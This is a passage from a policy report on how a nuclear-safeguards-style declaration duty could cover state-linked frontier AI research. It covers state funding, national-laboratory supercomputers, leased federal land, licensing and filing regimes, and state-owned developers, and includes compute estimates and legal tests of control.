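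Writing two thousand short entries a year would be light work when divided among many governments. Officials would do more work beforehand, searching a much larger number of grants for the relevant ones. If they declared everything as a precaution, the international body would receive thousands of entries about small projects and might overlook the few that matter.

The simplest remedy is to let governments ignore grants below a minimum, say $100,000. This would remove much of the work, but it would also exempt the cheap experiments on small models that the clause is meant to cover. A better filter would be to also include the yearly question about training methods on the grant application, so that officials read only the applications where the answer is yes. Researchers who exaggerate the importance of their work would still add some needless entries.

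## Government laboratories and public supercomputers

Research can be state-linked because of where it takes place, even if the government does not fund it. This matters for AI because training requires very large computers, and governments own some of the largest. They also own land where companies want to build more.

An IAEA sample entry covers private research in a government laboratory, and a US regulation deals with government land that a private body leases. Together they settle most AI cases, but they lead to different answers when a company controls part of a public supercomputer.

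### Private research in a government laboratory

The sample entry is Ruritania's privately funded laser study, which takes place at a government laboratory, the Advanced Projects Agency. Ruritania declares both phases under Article 2.a.(i). The second phase, a cost estimate and a design for test equipment, is mostly paperwork at the agency's headquarters, so the link to government evidently doesn't depend on using special government equipment.

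The IAEA does not explain which part of the treaty's phrase the study meets. If the agency's own staff do the work, the government controls it in the ordinary sense, by directing its employees. If the sponsor sends its own researchers and only uses a room there, the government's link to the work is much weaker. The project's title, "RAPA Isotope Separation", seems to include the agency's initials, which suggests the agency runs the study itself.

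The example therefore clearly supports declaring AI research that laboratory staff do for a paying company. It gives less support for declaring the work of a company whose researchers log in remotely to a computer that the laboratory operates.

### Land that the government only owns

The Department of Commerce's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008) define a US government location as one that an agency owns or leases and also operates, either itself or through a contractor. Land that an agency owns but leases out does not count if the tenant "may independently decide the purposes for which the locations will be used".

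The words about contractors matter because contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE). Without those words, a laboratory that the government owns and funds could look like a private site.

The definition only helps to decide which department collects information for the US declaration. Research at DOE locations is outside the Commerce rules, but a private tenant on leased land reports to Commerce like any other company. The tenant's research may still be linked to the state. For example, if a ministry pays the tenant to do a project, that project is publicly funded.

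Even so, the test is sensible to borrow for AI because it depends on who decides what happens at the site, which is closer to the treaty's word "controlled" than ownership is. Most leases restrict the tenant, so a drafter would have to say which restrictions matter. A lease that limits the site to a data centre still lets the tenant choose its customers and models. If the government can choose or veto the research, the tenant is not independent in the sense the test requires.

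### The Genesis Mission and its partners

Since November 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) has led the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). By July 2026, it included 20 federal agencies, which had together committed more than $5 billion (FedScoop, *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*, 2026). In October, the DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported a total of 297 projects for the first year.

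AI research by laboratory staff clearly meets the state-link criterion, since the government owns the laboratories and pays for the work. Most of it would not be declared, however, because it applies AI to science and does not advance the frontier. AuroraGPT, a model developed in-house by Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is more likely to qualify. Its relevance to the frontier depends on whether Argonne's methods could also improve much larger models.

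The company partners are harder to classify. According to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026), eleven of them promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026, including $1 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. This support goes from the companies to the state, so it does not make the companies' own research publicly funded. Some of them may still receive public funding through grants, because the DOE also makes awards to teams. Wilkinson reports that more companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the first 278 team awards.

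*Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports that companies contribute to the mission in the hope of later revenue. A company that pays for a joint project inside a national laboratory for this reason is in much the same position as the private sponsor of the laser study. The government would declare the joint project but not the company's other research.

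Laboratories also run models that companies have already trained. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Argonne offers researchers open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Historic $100B AI Hub Rises on Kentucky Nuclear Site* (Investing News Network, 2026) reports that OpenAI is deploying its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A state would not have to declare a laboratory's use of a finished model to study a fusion reactor, because that is not research on AI, but it would have to declare the work if the laboratory used the model to look for better training methods.

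### Who controls the machine

Lux is a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that opened to scientific users in November 2026. The laboratory operates it, and the chip company AMD supplied most of the hardware and part of the money. About half of Lux's computing time goes to the Genesis Mission and the rest is available to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). AMD's share is for sale, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026).

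The first Genesis projects on Lux include fusion plant design, models for 3D-printed alloys and river forecasts. These are state-linked but probably not frontier-relevant. Suppose, however, that a start-up buys time from AMD to test a new way of training language models:

- Under the IAEA's example, the government should probably declare the test, because it takes place on a machine in a government laboratory and the laboratory's staff keep the machine running.
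- By analogy with the leased-land rule, the government could leave the test out, because AMD chooses its customers and the start-up decides what to study.

The regulation itself does not help AMD, because Oak Ridge is still a government location. It would be better to declare the test. The laboratory has to give users accounts and manage their jobs, so it can find out who they are and ask for a general description of their work. This kind of access to information justified a firm duty for state-linked research in the first place.

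Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne, could raise the same issue on a much larger scale. The DOE, Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle announced it in October 2025, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, along with a smaller system, Equinox, with 10,000. They expected Equinox in the first half of 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*. But in November 2026 Oak Ridge described Lux as the first major addition to the DOE's computing for the Genesis Mission, which suggests that neither Argonne machine was yet in full use.

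In July 2026 Argonne was still looking for partners for a centre the size of Solstice. It expected to need at least $6 billion of private finance in the first 18 months, according to Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. It also asked organisations whether they might want to reserve capacity. A frontier developer could therefore use its own money to train a model on a machine at a national laboratory. The contract would determine whether Argonne operated the machine or only provided the site, and an AI clause would have to specify which arrangements count.

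### Federal land for private data centres

The DOE has also offered parts of its old nuclear sites to companies that want to build data centres. The projects were at different stages in the second half of 2026:

- At Paducah in Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield is to lease land, then develop and operate a $100 billion campus. The DOE asked for projects "solely funded by the applicants", according to POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*.
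- At Portsmouth in Ohio, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and its affiliate plan a 10-gigawatt data centre. The DOE expected construction to begin in 2026, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026).
- At Savannah River in South Carolina, the DOE's nuclear security agency chose the contractor Amentum in July to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre. This was not a final award, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*.
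- At Oak Ridge, the DOE had asked for private proposals but by August was not taking them up, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

Paducah fits the leased-land exception well. Brookfield, not the DOE, was discussing the use of the space with commercial partners, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). If a frontier developer with no other link to the state becomes a tenant there, the government would declare none of the developer's research at the site.

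Portsmouth is less clear, because the DOE expects it to support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. If the department can require computing time for this work, it decides some of the site's uses. It would then be sensible to treat the department's projects as state-linked and leave out those of other tenants.

The exception could leave out a lot of computing. POWER puts the computing load at Paducah at more than 1.2 gigawatts. If each AI chip and its share of the other equipment need 2 kilowatts, that is enough for about 600,000 chips, six times as many as Argonne wants. But the government would have no more control over those chips than if Brookfield had put them on its own land.

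### Who gets public computing time

Most public supercomputers are shared by many projects, and governments allot the time in different ways:

- INCITE is a yearly DOE competition for time on the largest open machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Researchers from universities, laboratories and companies can apply, and reviewers consider both the science and whether the project can make good use of the machine.
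- The US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers and teachers time on public machines, as well as credits and tools that companies contribute.
- The AI Factories are centres that the EU and participating countries set up through EuroHPC, their joint supercomputing body. They support start-ups and small companies as well as researchers.
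- Isambard-AI in Bristol is part of the UK's public AI research resource. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips and serves mainly British researchers.
- Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, has about 10,750 chips of the same kind. Its users are mostly scientists, including the universities behind a Swiss programme to build open language models.

South Korea and India emphasize subsidies more. In August 2025 the Korean science ministry chose five teams, led by companies such as LG and SK Telecom, to build national AI models with public support, including chips. India pays part of the cost when approved users rent chips from private data centres. In both countries, the state is linked to the work through funding, as with a grant, rather than through where the work is done.

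Free time on a public machine links a project to the government through both funding and place. At DOE facilities, users who intend to publish their results generally pay nothing, while those who want to keep them private pay the full cost. Paying users are linked only through place, so a government that declared only "funded" research would miss the projects the public learns least about.

Some machines involve several governments. One of the AI Factories, HammerHAI, is a €55 million system for Stuttgart. EuroHPC, a German federal ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg are paying for it, according to HPE, which is building it. If a French start-up received computing time on it, Germany, as the host, would declare the project. France would also have to declare it if a French ministry had funded or commissioned the research, since the duty covers state-linked work "anywhere".

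In an IAEA example, specialists from Ruritania's agency take part in a study of nuclear waste in a neighbouring country, Uratopia, and Ruritania declares it. If both countries declared a joint AI project in this way, the international body might receive two entries for it, but each would name the foreign partner, so the body could match them.

### How much training an allocation allows

The AI chips in these machines are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A rough estimate of the compute that a project can get from them is:

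> FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful training. It is below 100% because chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for one another.

An allocation of one million hours on Nvidia's H100, a common AI GPU released in 2022, provides about 1.4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) at 40% utilisation. The H100's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, a usual format for training, and a million GPU-hours is 3.6 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, so the allocation is roughly 0.3% of that.

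The 40% is reasonable for a well-run project, since Meta reported 38–43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. A small team on an unfamiliar machine may do worse. Epoch's figure is an outside estimate for a model from July 2025, and newer frontier models may have needed more. If so, the allocation is an even smaller share of a frontier run.

Scientists have already trained general-purpose language models on public machines. The compute for such a model is roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a short piece of training text). This gives the following estimates for four of them:

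| Model and year | Public machine | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 0.08% |
| Fugaku-LLM, 2024 | Fugaku, Japan | 13 billion | 380 billion | 3.0 × 10²² | 0.006% |
| EuroLLM-9B, 2024 | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 0.04% |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3% |

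The comparison slightly understates how close BLOOM was to the frontier when it was released, with about as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Apertus is the best guide to what a public project could do more recently, and it used about an eightieth of the compute in Epoch's estimate.

A machine with 100,000 GPUs would be very different, but the usual advertised speeds are a poor basis for this calculation. HotHardware gives 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for each of their 110,000 GPUs, and warns that this almost certainly refers to very low-precision numbers. Nvidia's highest figures for Blackwell are for 4-bit numbers and apply only when the chip can skip many of the zeros. Without that shortcut the speed halves, and with 16-bit numbers it falls by a further three-quarters, to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

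With that correction, and 40% utilisation throughout, the results are:

| Use | Compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All of Isambard-AI for 90 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3% |
| All of Alps for 90 days | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 7% |
| AMD's half of Lux for a year | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 62% |
| 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 156% |

A public machine of this size could therefore match the Grok 4 run in 90 days with Blackwell chips, but not with H100s. Using the advertised speed would have inflated the Blackwell result eightfold. The figure for Lux assumes that each node, the unit Oak Ridge uses to count computing time, has eight GPUs. It also uses half the 8-bit speed that TechRadar reports.

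The machine that Argonne wants would be in the same class as one that a frontier developer has used. According to a press release from NVIDIA and Oracle, OpenAI has trained and served GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in September 2026, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. The companies do not state how many of the GPUs the training used, or for how long.

A public facility is unlikely to give one project the whole machine for 90 days, since every other user would have to wait. A tenth of the Blackwell machine for the same period would provide 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 16% of the Grok 4 estimate and more than ten times the compute for Apertus. Even a shared machine of this size would therefore greatly extend what a publicly hosted project could train.

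### Which hosted work to declare

Two kinds of hosted work deserve an entry: research on better or cheaper training methods, and the training of large general-purpose models. The research should be included at any scale, because a few thousand GPU-hours can be enough to test an idea. For training, a drafter could set a threshold of, say, 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about seven million H100-hours. None of the four models above reaches it, but AMD's half of Lux could provide that much compute in under three months.

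Routine scientific use of AI doesn't need an entry, however much computing time it takes. A single test on a public machine also doesn't make a company's whole research programme state-linked. In the earlier example of a company with a small free allocation, the laser study supports declaring at most the test and the method under study.

Governments already publish something close to a declaration for much of this work. INCITE's list of awards gives each project's title, lead researcher, institution, machine and amount of computing time, with a short description. An international body could find most of what it needs there.

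But these lists mainly cover time that researchers win in open competitions. They exclude classified machines, and may also leave out the laboratory's own work, time its managers allocate directly, and customers who pay to keep their work private. They are therefore especially likely to miss the projects that would probably most interest a frontier developer, such as one given a large reserved block of time at Argonne.

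Public lists of supercomputers also depend on the reports their compilers receive. LineShine, a Chinese public machine, led the November 2026 edition of the Top500 supercomputer ranking, but the organizers had received no reports of other big new systems from China, according to The Vanguard USA. The ranking is also a weak guide to AI capacity because it tests 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for training.

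A declaration would therefore add information, but it could be short. The IAEA lets states attach extra information to their entries. Under a similar rule, a government could attach the published list of projects, mark the relevant ones and add any that are missing. The list would describe what researchers planned, and the yearly update would add what they had done. Companies that don't want their names on a public list would have less reason to object to a declaration, because the protocol requires the IAEA to protect confidential information and an AI treaty could require the same.

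## Specifically authorized: licences, filings and government tests

A government may neither pay for research nor host it, but still have given permission for it. The Additional Protocol treats research as state-linked if the state has "specifically authorized" it. A company's research can stand in one of three positions:

- It is merely legal. No law forbids it, and the company doesn't have to tell anyone about it.
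- It falls under general rules. The company must follow laws on, say, electrical safety or personal data, but can start work without asking an official.
- The state has permitted it by name. The company applied, and an official who could have refused said yes.

"Specifically authorized", in its ordinary meaning, covers only permission given by name. US nuclear regulators already used "specific" this way when governments negotiated the protocol. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues a "specific" licence for radioactive material to a named applicant, while a "general" licence usually covers anyone who meets its conditions, without an application. Many of the officials involved would have known this distinction, although one country's usage can't settle what a treaty means.

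### What "specifically" changes

The account of the article in the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* does not explain why the negotiators added "specifically" after Draft 4. The history's third volume, which follows the drafting article by article, may explain it. Arms Control Law links to that volume.

The word "specifically" can only take research out of the firm duty. The negotiators also added it to Article 2.b.(i), so private enrichment research under a general permit moves to the best-efforts duty. Private reactor research under a similar permit is covered by neither article.

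Under the IAEA's guidelines, "licensing" counts as state involvement, which seems to conflict with the committee's view that general regulation gave governments too little authority over private research. The two are consistent if "licensing" means a licence for the research itself. An applicant for such a licence has to describe the work, and the government can require reports on it as a condition of the licence. Under general regulation such as fire inspection, an inspector learns only whether the laboratory building is safe.

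For a case in between, suppose a company holds a licence to run a fuel factory, and its engineers design a better press for fuel pellets without using any uranium. The regulator licensed the factory, not the new press. On the broad reading, the factory licence may be enough to make the research specifically authorized. On the narrow reading it isn't, and because fuel fabrication isn't one of the stages in Article 2.b.(i), the government would not have to report the work under either research article.

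The IAEA concedes that the line between the two articles is sometimes difficult to draw, and suggests that states consult the agency case by case. In this example, the narrow reading seems better because the word "specifically" would otherwise add almost no meaning.

### South Korea's laser experiments

In January and February 2000, scientists at the state-run Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) used lasers to enrich a small amount of uranium. South Korea did not tell the IAEA until 23 August 2004, during talks about its first declarations under the Additional Protocol. It described the work as laboratory-scale experiments done without the government's knowledge, according to the IAEA (2004).

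The original purpose was to separate isotopes of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. KAERI did not report the uranium work to the science ministry until late June 2004. The IAEA (2004) told its Board of Governors that inspectors visited the KAERI site from 30 August to 4 September, and that they also visited companies that had made parts for the lasers.

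The experiments produced about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium. The Japan Times' *IAEA raps South Korea over secret nuclear research* reports that the enrichment averaged 10.2% and reached 77%, which is close to weapons grade. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, called the failure to report the work "a matter of serious concern", and the Board agreed, according to the IAEA (2004) account of its November meeting. But the quantities were small, and ElBaradei told reporters he had seen no sign that the experiments had continued. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that he also noted South Korea's cooperation and tighter controls on nuclear material. The Board made no formal finding of non-compliance.

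According to Dawn, a South Korean official told reporters that the government should have reported the test beforehand "because it used a nuclear material", not because of the experiment itself. South Korea had not broken the research clause, because the clause covers only work without nuclear material and the country's protocol was not in force until February 2004.

If the same team had instead worked in 2005 on lasers for enriching uranium, without using any uranium, South Korea would still have had to declare the work even if the ministry had not known about it, because authorization is only one of the four possible links. KAERI belonged to the state, and the team presumably used its money and equipment. The firm duty therefore covers research that a government funds without authorizing, even research that it would have forbidden.

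It is also debatable whether the work was unauthorized. South Korean officials told the IAEA that the scientists had acted without the government's "knowledge or authorization". But *News Roundup* (2004), from the US watchdog group POGO, reported that KAERI's president, Chang In Soon, had personally authorized the experiment. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* reported that a source in Vienna also doubted the official account because the work took place in government facilities.

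Whether Chang's approval counts as the state's depends on who can act for the state. Under the general law of state responsibility, a government body's conduct counts as the state's own even when the body exceeds its powers, but a research institute isn't always a government body in that sense. The same doubt would arise if the director of a national laboratory approved an AI training run without the ministry's knowledge. The answer would rarely matter, because the laboratory's funding would already link the run to the state.

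Approval of one project also shouldn't extend to another that uses the same equipment. If the ministry had approved the gadolinium work, that would not have authorized anyone to enrich uranium. Similarly, a health agency that approves a project on medical scans has not specifically authorized the team to test a new way of training language models on the same computers.

The timing of South Korea's disclosure suggests that preparing a declaration can bring hidden work to light. KAERI told the ministry about the work roughly four months after South Korea ratified the protocol, which the Arms Control Association dates to February 2004. KAERI may instead have feared discovery. According to the source who spoke to Arms Control Today, the IAEA had already tried more than once to inspect facilities linked to the laser programme, and South Korea had refused. The protocol gave inspectors wider access,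 and KAERI still had the contaminated equipment in storage. An AI team that had tested a training method on a few computers would leave much less for an inspector to find.

### What AI regulators permit today

Five current arrangements look like candidates for state authorization of AI research:

| Arrangement | What the state permits | Can it refuse? | Is the training research "specifically authorized"? |
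|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing of generative AI services | Offering a service to the public | Yes | Not on the narrow reading, but arguably on the broad one |
| Notification of large models under the EU AI Act | Nothing | No, although it can later restrict sales | No |
| Tests by US and UK government institutes | Nothing | No | No |
| US export licences for AI chips | The export of particular chips to a particular buyer | Yes | Not on the narrow reading, unless the licence names the research |
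| White House accord of September 2026 | Nothing | No | No |

China's filing system comes closest to a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, officials examine the service and can hold it back. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

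The same rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without filing. If it files, officials learn something about how the model was made, because the developer has to check samples of its training data and test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, but the main training run is over by then. If officials refuse the filing, the company can't offer the service to the public, but it can keep the model and continue its research.

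On the narrow reading, China authorizes the service but not the training. A supporter of the broad reading could answer that this is "licensing", and that the regulator already has on file much of the information a declaration would need. That is a reasonable argument for declaring the model behind the service, but a weak one for declaring everything else the developer is working on.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once its general-purpose model meets the Act's criterion for high-impact capabilities, or once the company knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The notice can therefore arrive during training, which makes it more useful than China's filing for learning about research early.

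But the company doesn't have to wait for an answer. It can argue that its model does not pose the risks the Act is meant to address. The Commission can reject that argument, but its decision only determines which duties apply. The Commission can later restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market, which again concerns its sale.

The protocol's drafts suggest that a government does not tacitly authorize research just by knowing about it and doing nothing. In Draft 2 of a neighbouring article, on plans for the fuel cycle, the Secretariat covered activities "owned, funded or authorized by, or otherwise coming to the knowledge of" the state, according to the Brookhaven history. The drafters therefore treated knowledge as separate from authorization, and they later removed the words about knowledge. A company's notice to the Commission gives the EU only knowledge. The same is true of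 the reports that some US state laws require from developers.

In the EU case, it is also unclear which government would declare. The notice goes to the Commission, so the French government might not know that a French developer had sent one. Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem with Euratom, the European body that shares responsibility for safeguards with its member states, and recorded an understanding that left Euratom and those states to divide the work. An AI treaty could do the same, as long as either the state or the EU institution ends up with the duty to declare.

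Government testing is less like approval than it may look. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, for instance to see whether the models can help with cyberattacks. The US body, under its earlier name, signed voluntary agreements for such access with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and other parts of government, but they cannot themselves stop a release or a training run.

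The institutes' own research is a separate matter because governments pay for it. Measuring what a model can do would not usually count as frontier-relevant. But testers sometimes build tools that help a model perform better, to avoid underestimating it. If such a tool could raise the capability of frontier models in general, the government would have to declare the project as its own research, but not the developer's training.

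Export licences are real permissions, and governments sometimes refuse them. The US Department of Commerce licenses exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. In January 2026 it began to review sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. An application describes the chips, the buyer and the intended use. If the stated use is "a commercial data centre", the licence authorizes the sale, but the buyer or its customers decide what to train.

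A more precise licence could change the result. If the department allowed a foreign university to buy 2,000 chips only for a named project on cheaper training, the United States would have specifically authorized that research, even on the narrow reading. Because the clause covers research "carried out anywhere", the United States would have to declare work in another country that it neither paid for nor directed. The department would at least have a description of the project on file.

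US export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A chip designer may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer joins a project. Such a licence is more closely tied to research than a licence to sell chips, but it only permits one person's access, and the project can usually go ahead without that person.

The White House accord is the simplest of the five cases. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to AP. The companies made promises to the government but did not ask for its permission, so the government has no request to refuse.

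### Where governments do authorize research by name

If "authorized" is read narrowly, none of the five arrangements, in its usual form, authorizes training. China's filing and the chip licences are permissions to offer or sell something, and the other three aren't permissions. There are exceptions elsewhere, though most are small.

Granting computing time on a public machine is one form of specific authorization. When reviewers in the US INCITE programme approve a proposal, they permit a named project that they could have turned down. But the project is already linked to the state because it runs on a public machine, so the word "authorized" adds little to the category.

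Another form of specific authorization is the regulatory sandbox, which the EU AI Act requires member states to provide. A company agrees a plan with a national authority, then develops, trains or tests an AI system under the authority's supervision for a limited time. The plan identifies the work, and the authority can refuse to admit the project. If a start-up with no public money tested a cheaper training method in a sandbox, the government would have to declare the project. However, sandboxes are mainly for new products from smaller companies, and a frontier developer can train its models without entering one.

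A drafter could make all this explicit with a short definition:

Research is "specifically authorized" if a state body has permitted it in a decision that identifies the research, and could have refused that permission.

This definition covers INCITE projects and sandbox plans but not permission to sell a finished model. If a state introduced a licence to train large models, the definition would cover that too, which would bring private developers under the firm duty.

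The main objection is that the definition leaves out models about which a regulator already has detailed information. China could easily produce a useful entry on each model behind a filed service. But if filing counted as authorization, China would declare the development of hundreds of services, while the United States would declare nothing for similar American companies, which need no permission to release a model. A government could also shorten its declaration by replacing a licence with a notice. States would then have an incentive to regulate less, which is a good reason to keep release permits out of this part of the clause. If states want information on finished models, they can ask for it in a separate article that applies to all developers, licensed or not.

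## Controlled: state-owned and state-influenced developers

A government can also be linked to research through the organisation that does it. For instance, a state-owned bank may pay for an AI model out of its profits and train it on its own computers, without asking any official for permission. Whether its government must declare the research then depends on the meaning of "controlled", which the Additional Protocol does not define.

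In the protocol, "controlled" describes the research, not the company. A government could therefore argue that it owns a developer but leaves the research to the scientists. The IAEA's examples of state involvement make this harder to argue, because they include ownership and "administrative control".

Control comes in several degrees:

| Form of control | What the government can do |
|---|---|
| Majority ownership | Choose the board, and through it set the research budget |
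| Power to appoint managers | Replace a director who ignores its wishes, even if it owns few shares or none |
| Veto or special share | Block certain decisions, but not start a project |
| Direction of a particular project | Decide what the researchers do |
| Informal influence | Persuade the company, without any formal right to insist |

Under the narrow reading of "controlled", a state controls research only if it directs the particular project. Under the broad reading, majority ownership of the developer, the power to appoint its managers, or a veto that covers research also counts as control. Informal influence is the hardest case, and it matters most for China.

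### Tests of control in other law

The usual starting point in international law is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). They set out when a state is responsible for what somebody else does:

- Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries and courts. It includes the organs of local governments, which matters because Abu Dhabi is one of seven emirates and several Chinese laboratories belong to cities.
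- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that guards a state prison, but only while they use those powers.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct in question.

Ownership alone does not meet any of these tests. A state-owned company is legally separate from its owner, so the state is not normally responsible for the company's acts, but it may be if it uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* (Bekker, 2023) quotes a UN definition of state-owned enterprises that includes companies in which the government has only a "significant minority" interest, if that interest is controlling. A company can therefore be state-owned in the economic sense without the state being responsible for what it does.

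Two international courts disagreed about how much control makes a state responsible for a group's acts under the rule that became Article 8. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and equipped. The court held that this support was not enough, because responsibility required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

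The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal set a lower standard in its 1999 appeal judgment in the Duško Tadić case. The state needed only "overall control" of an organised armed group, which meant supporting the group and helping to organise or plan its military activities. It didn't have to order each act. In 2007 the International Court of Justice refused to use this test for state responsibility.

A similar dispute arose over state-owned companies under the WTO's subsidy rules, which apply to governments and "public bodies". US investigators had treated Chinese producers of steel and rubber as public bodies because the state owned most of their shares. A WTO panel accepted that any entity a government controls is a public body. On appeal, the Appellate Body instead defined a public body as an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority", as *What Is a ‘Public Body’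 for the Purpose of Determining a Subsidy* explains.

Argentina, Australia and Canada supported the control test, while Saudi Arabia opposed it, according to *The Appellate Body and the Meaning of "Public Body"* (2011). Critics of the ruling say its words about governmental authority are not in the agreement. WITA, a trade policy forum in Washington, published a statement warning that the ruling's test misses "a potentially vast number" of government-controlled companies.

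In practice the difference may be smaller. In *United States – Definitive Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties on Certain Products from China* (2011), the WTO's Appellate Body still let the United States treat China's state-owned banks as public bodies, partly because the government appointed their chief executives. Later rulings put more weight on whether a government has "meaningful control", according to *The "public body" enquiry in WTO disputes*. In *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and WTO's Anti-Subsidy Regime*, Chiang (2018) studied 45 US duty orders against China and concluded that state-owned companies can still qualify as public bodies. One reason is that investigators may rely on the facts they have if a government does not supply better ones.

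Suppose a state owns 60% of an AI developer and appoints its board, but the researchers choose their own projects. The tests give these results:

| Test | Would it attribute the research to the state? |
|---|---|
| Article 4 | No, unless the developer is really part of the government |
| Article 5 | No, unless the research is an exercise of public powers |
| Article 8, with "effective control" | No, unless the government directed the particular project |
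| "Overall control", by analogy | Possibly, if the government helps to plan the research programme |
| WTO panel | Yes |
| WTO Appellate Body | Not because of ownership alone |

Most of these tests would leave the research out, but they serve a different purpose from a declaration. A state that is responsible for a wrongful act may have to pay compensation, so it is reasonable to require a close link between the state and the act. The WTO rules can lead to extra duties on a country's exports. A government admits no fault by declaring a research project, and declaring one project too many adds only a few paragraphs of text.

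The firm duty depends on what a government can find out. A majority owner can ask the managers about their research and replace them if they refuse to answer, so it makes sense to set a lower threshold than the law of state responsibility does. A drafter could define the word as follows:

Research is "controlled" by a state if a state body directs it, or can choose the management of the organisation that carries it out.

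The government would have to add up the stakes that all its ministries, funds, local authorities and state-owned companies hold in a developer. Otherwise it could avoid declaring the developer by dividing ownership among several of them.

### Developers that belong to states

The definition is easy to apply to most developers that states have set up. The models in the table are examples and are not always the newest.

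| Developer | Owners or founders | A notable model |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Part of a research council of the Abu Dhabi government | Falcon 180B, 2023 |
| G42, Abu Dhabi | Shareholders include the state fund Mubadala and Microsoft | K2 Think, 2025, with an Abu Dhabi university |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund 51%, Saudi Aramco 49% | ALLaM 34B, 2025 |
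| Sberbank, Russia | The Russian state, 50% plus one share | GigaChat 3 Ultra, 2025 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Founded with support from the science ministry and the city | Wu Dao 2.0, 2021 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Founded with support from the city | Intern-S1, 2025 |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Founded by the provincial and city governments | PanGu-α, 2021, with Huawei |

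The word "controlled" adds little for the three Chinese laboratories and the Technology Innovation Institute, because public money already links their research to the state.

The difference between the narrow and broad readings matters more for Sberbank, a profitable bank that can pay for its own models. On the narrow reading, Russia would declare only the bank's AI projects that the government directs or supports. On the broad reading, and under the definition above, it would declare all of the bank's frontier-relevant research.

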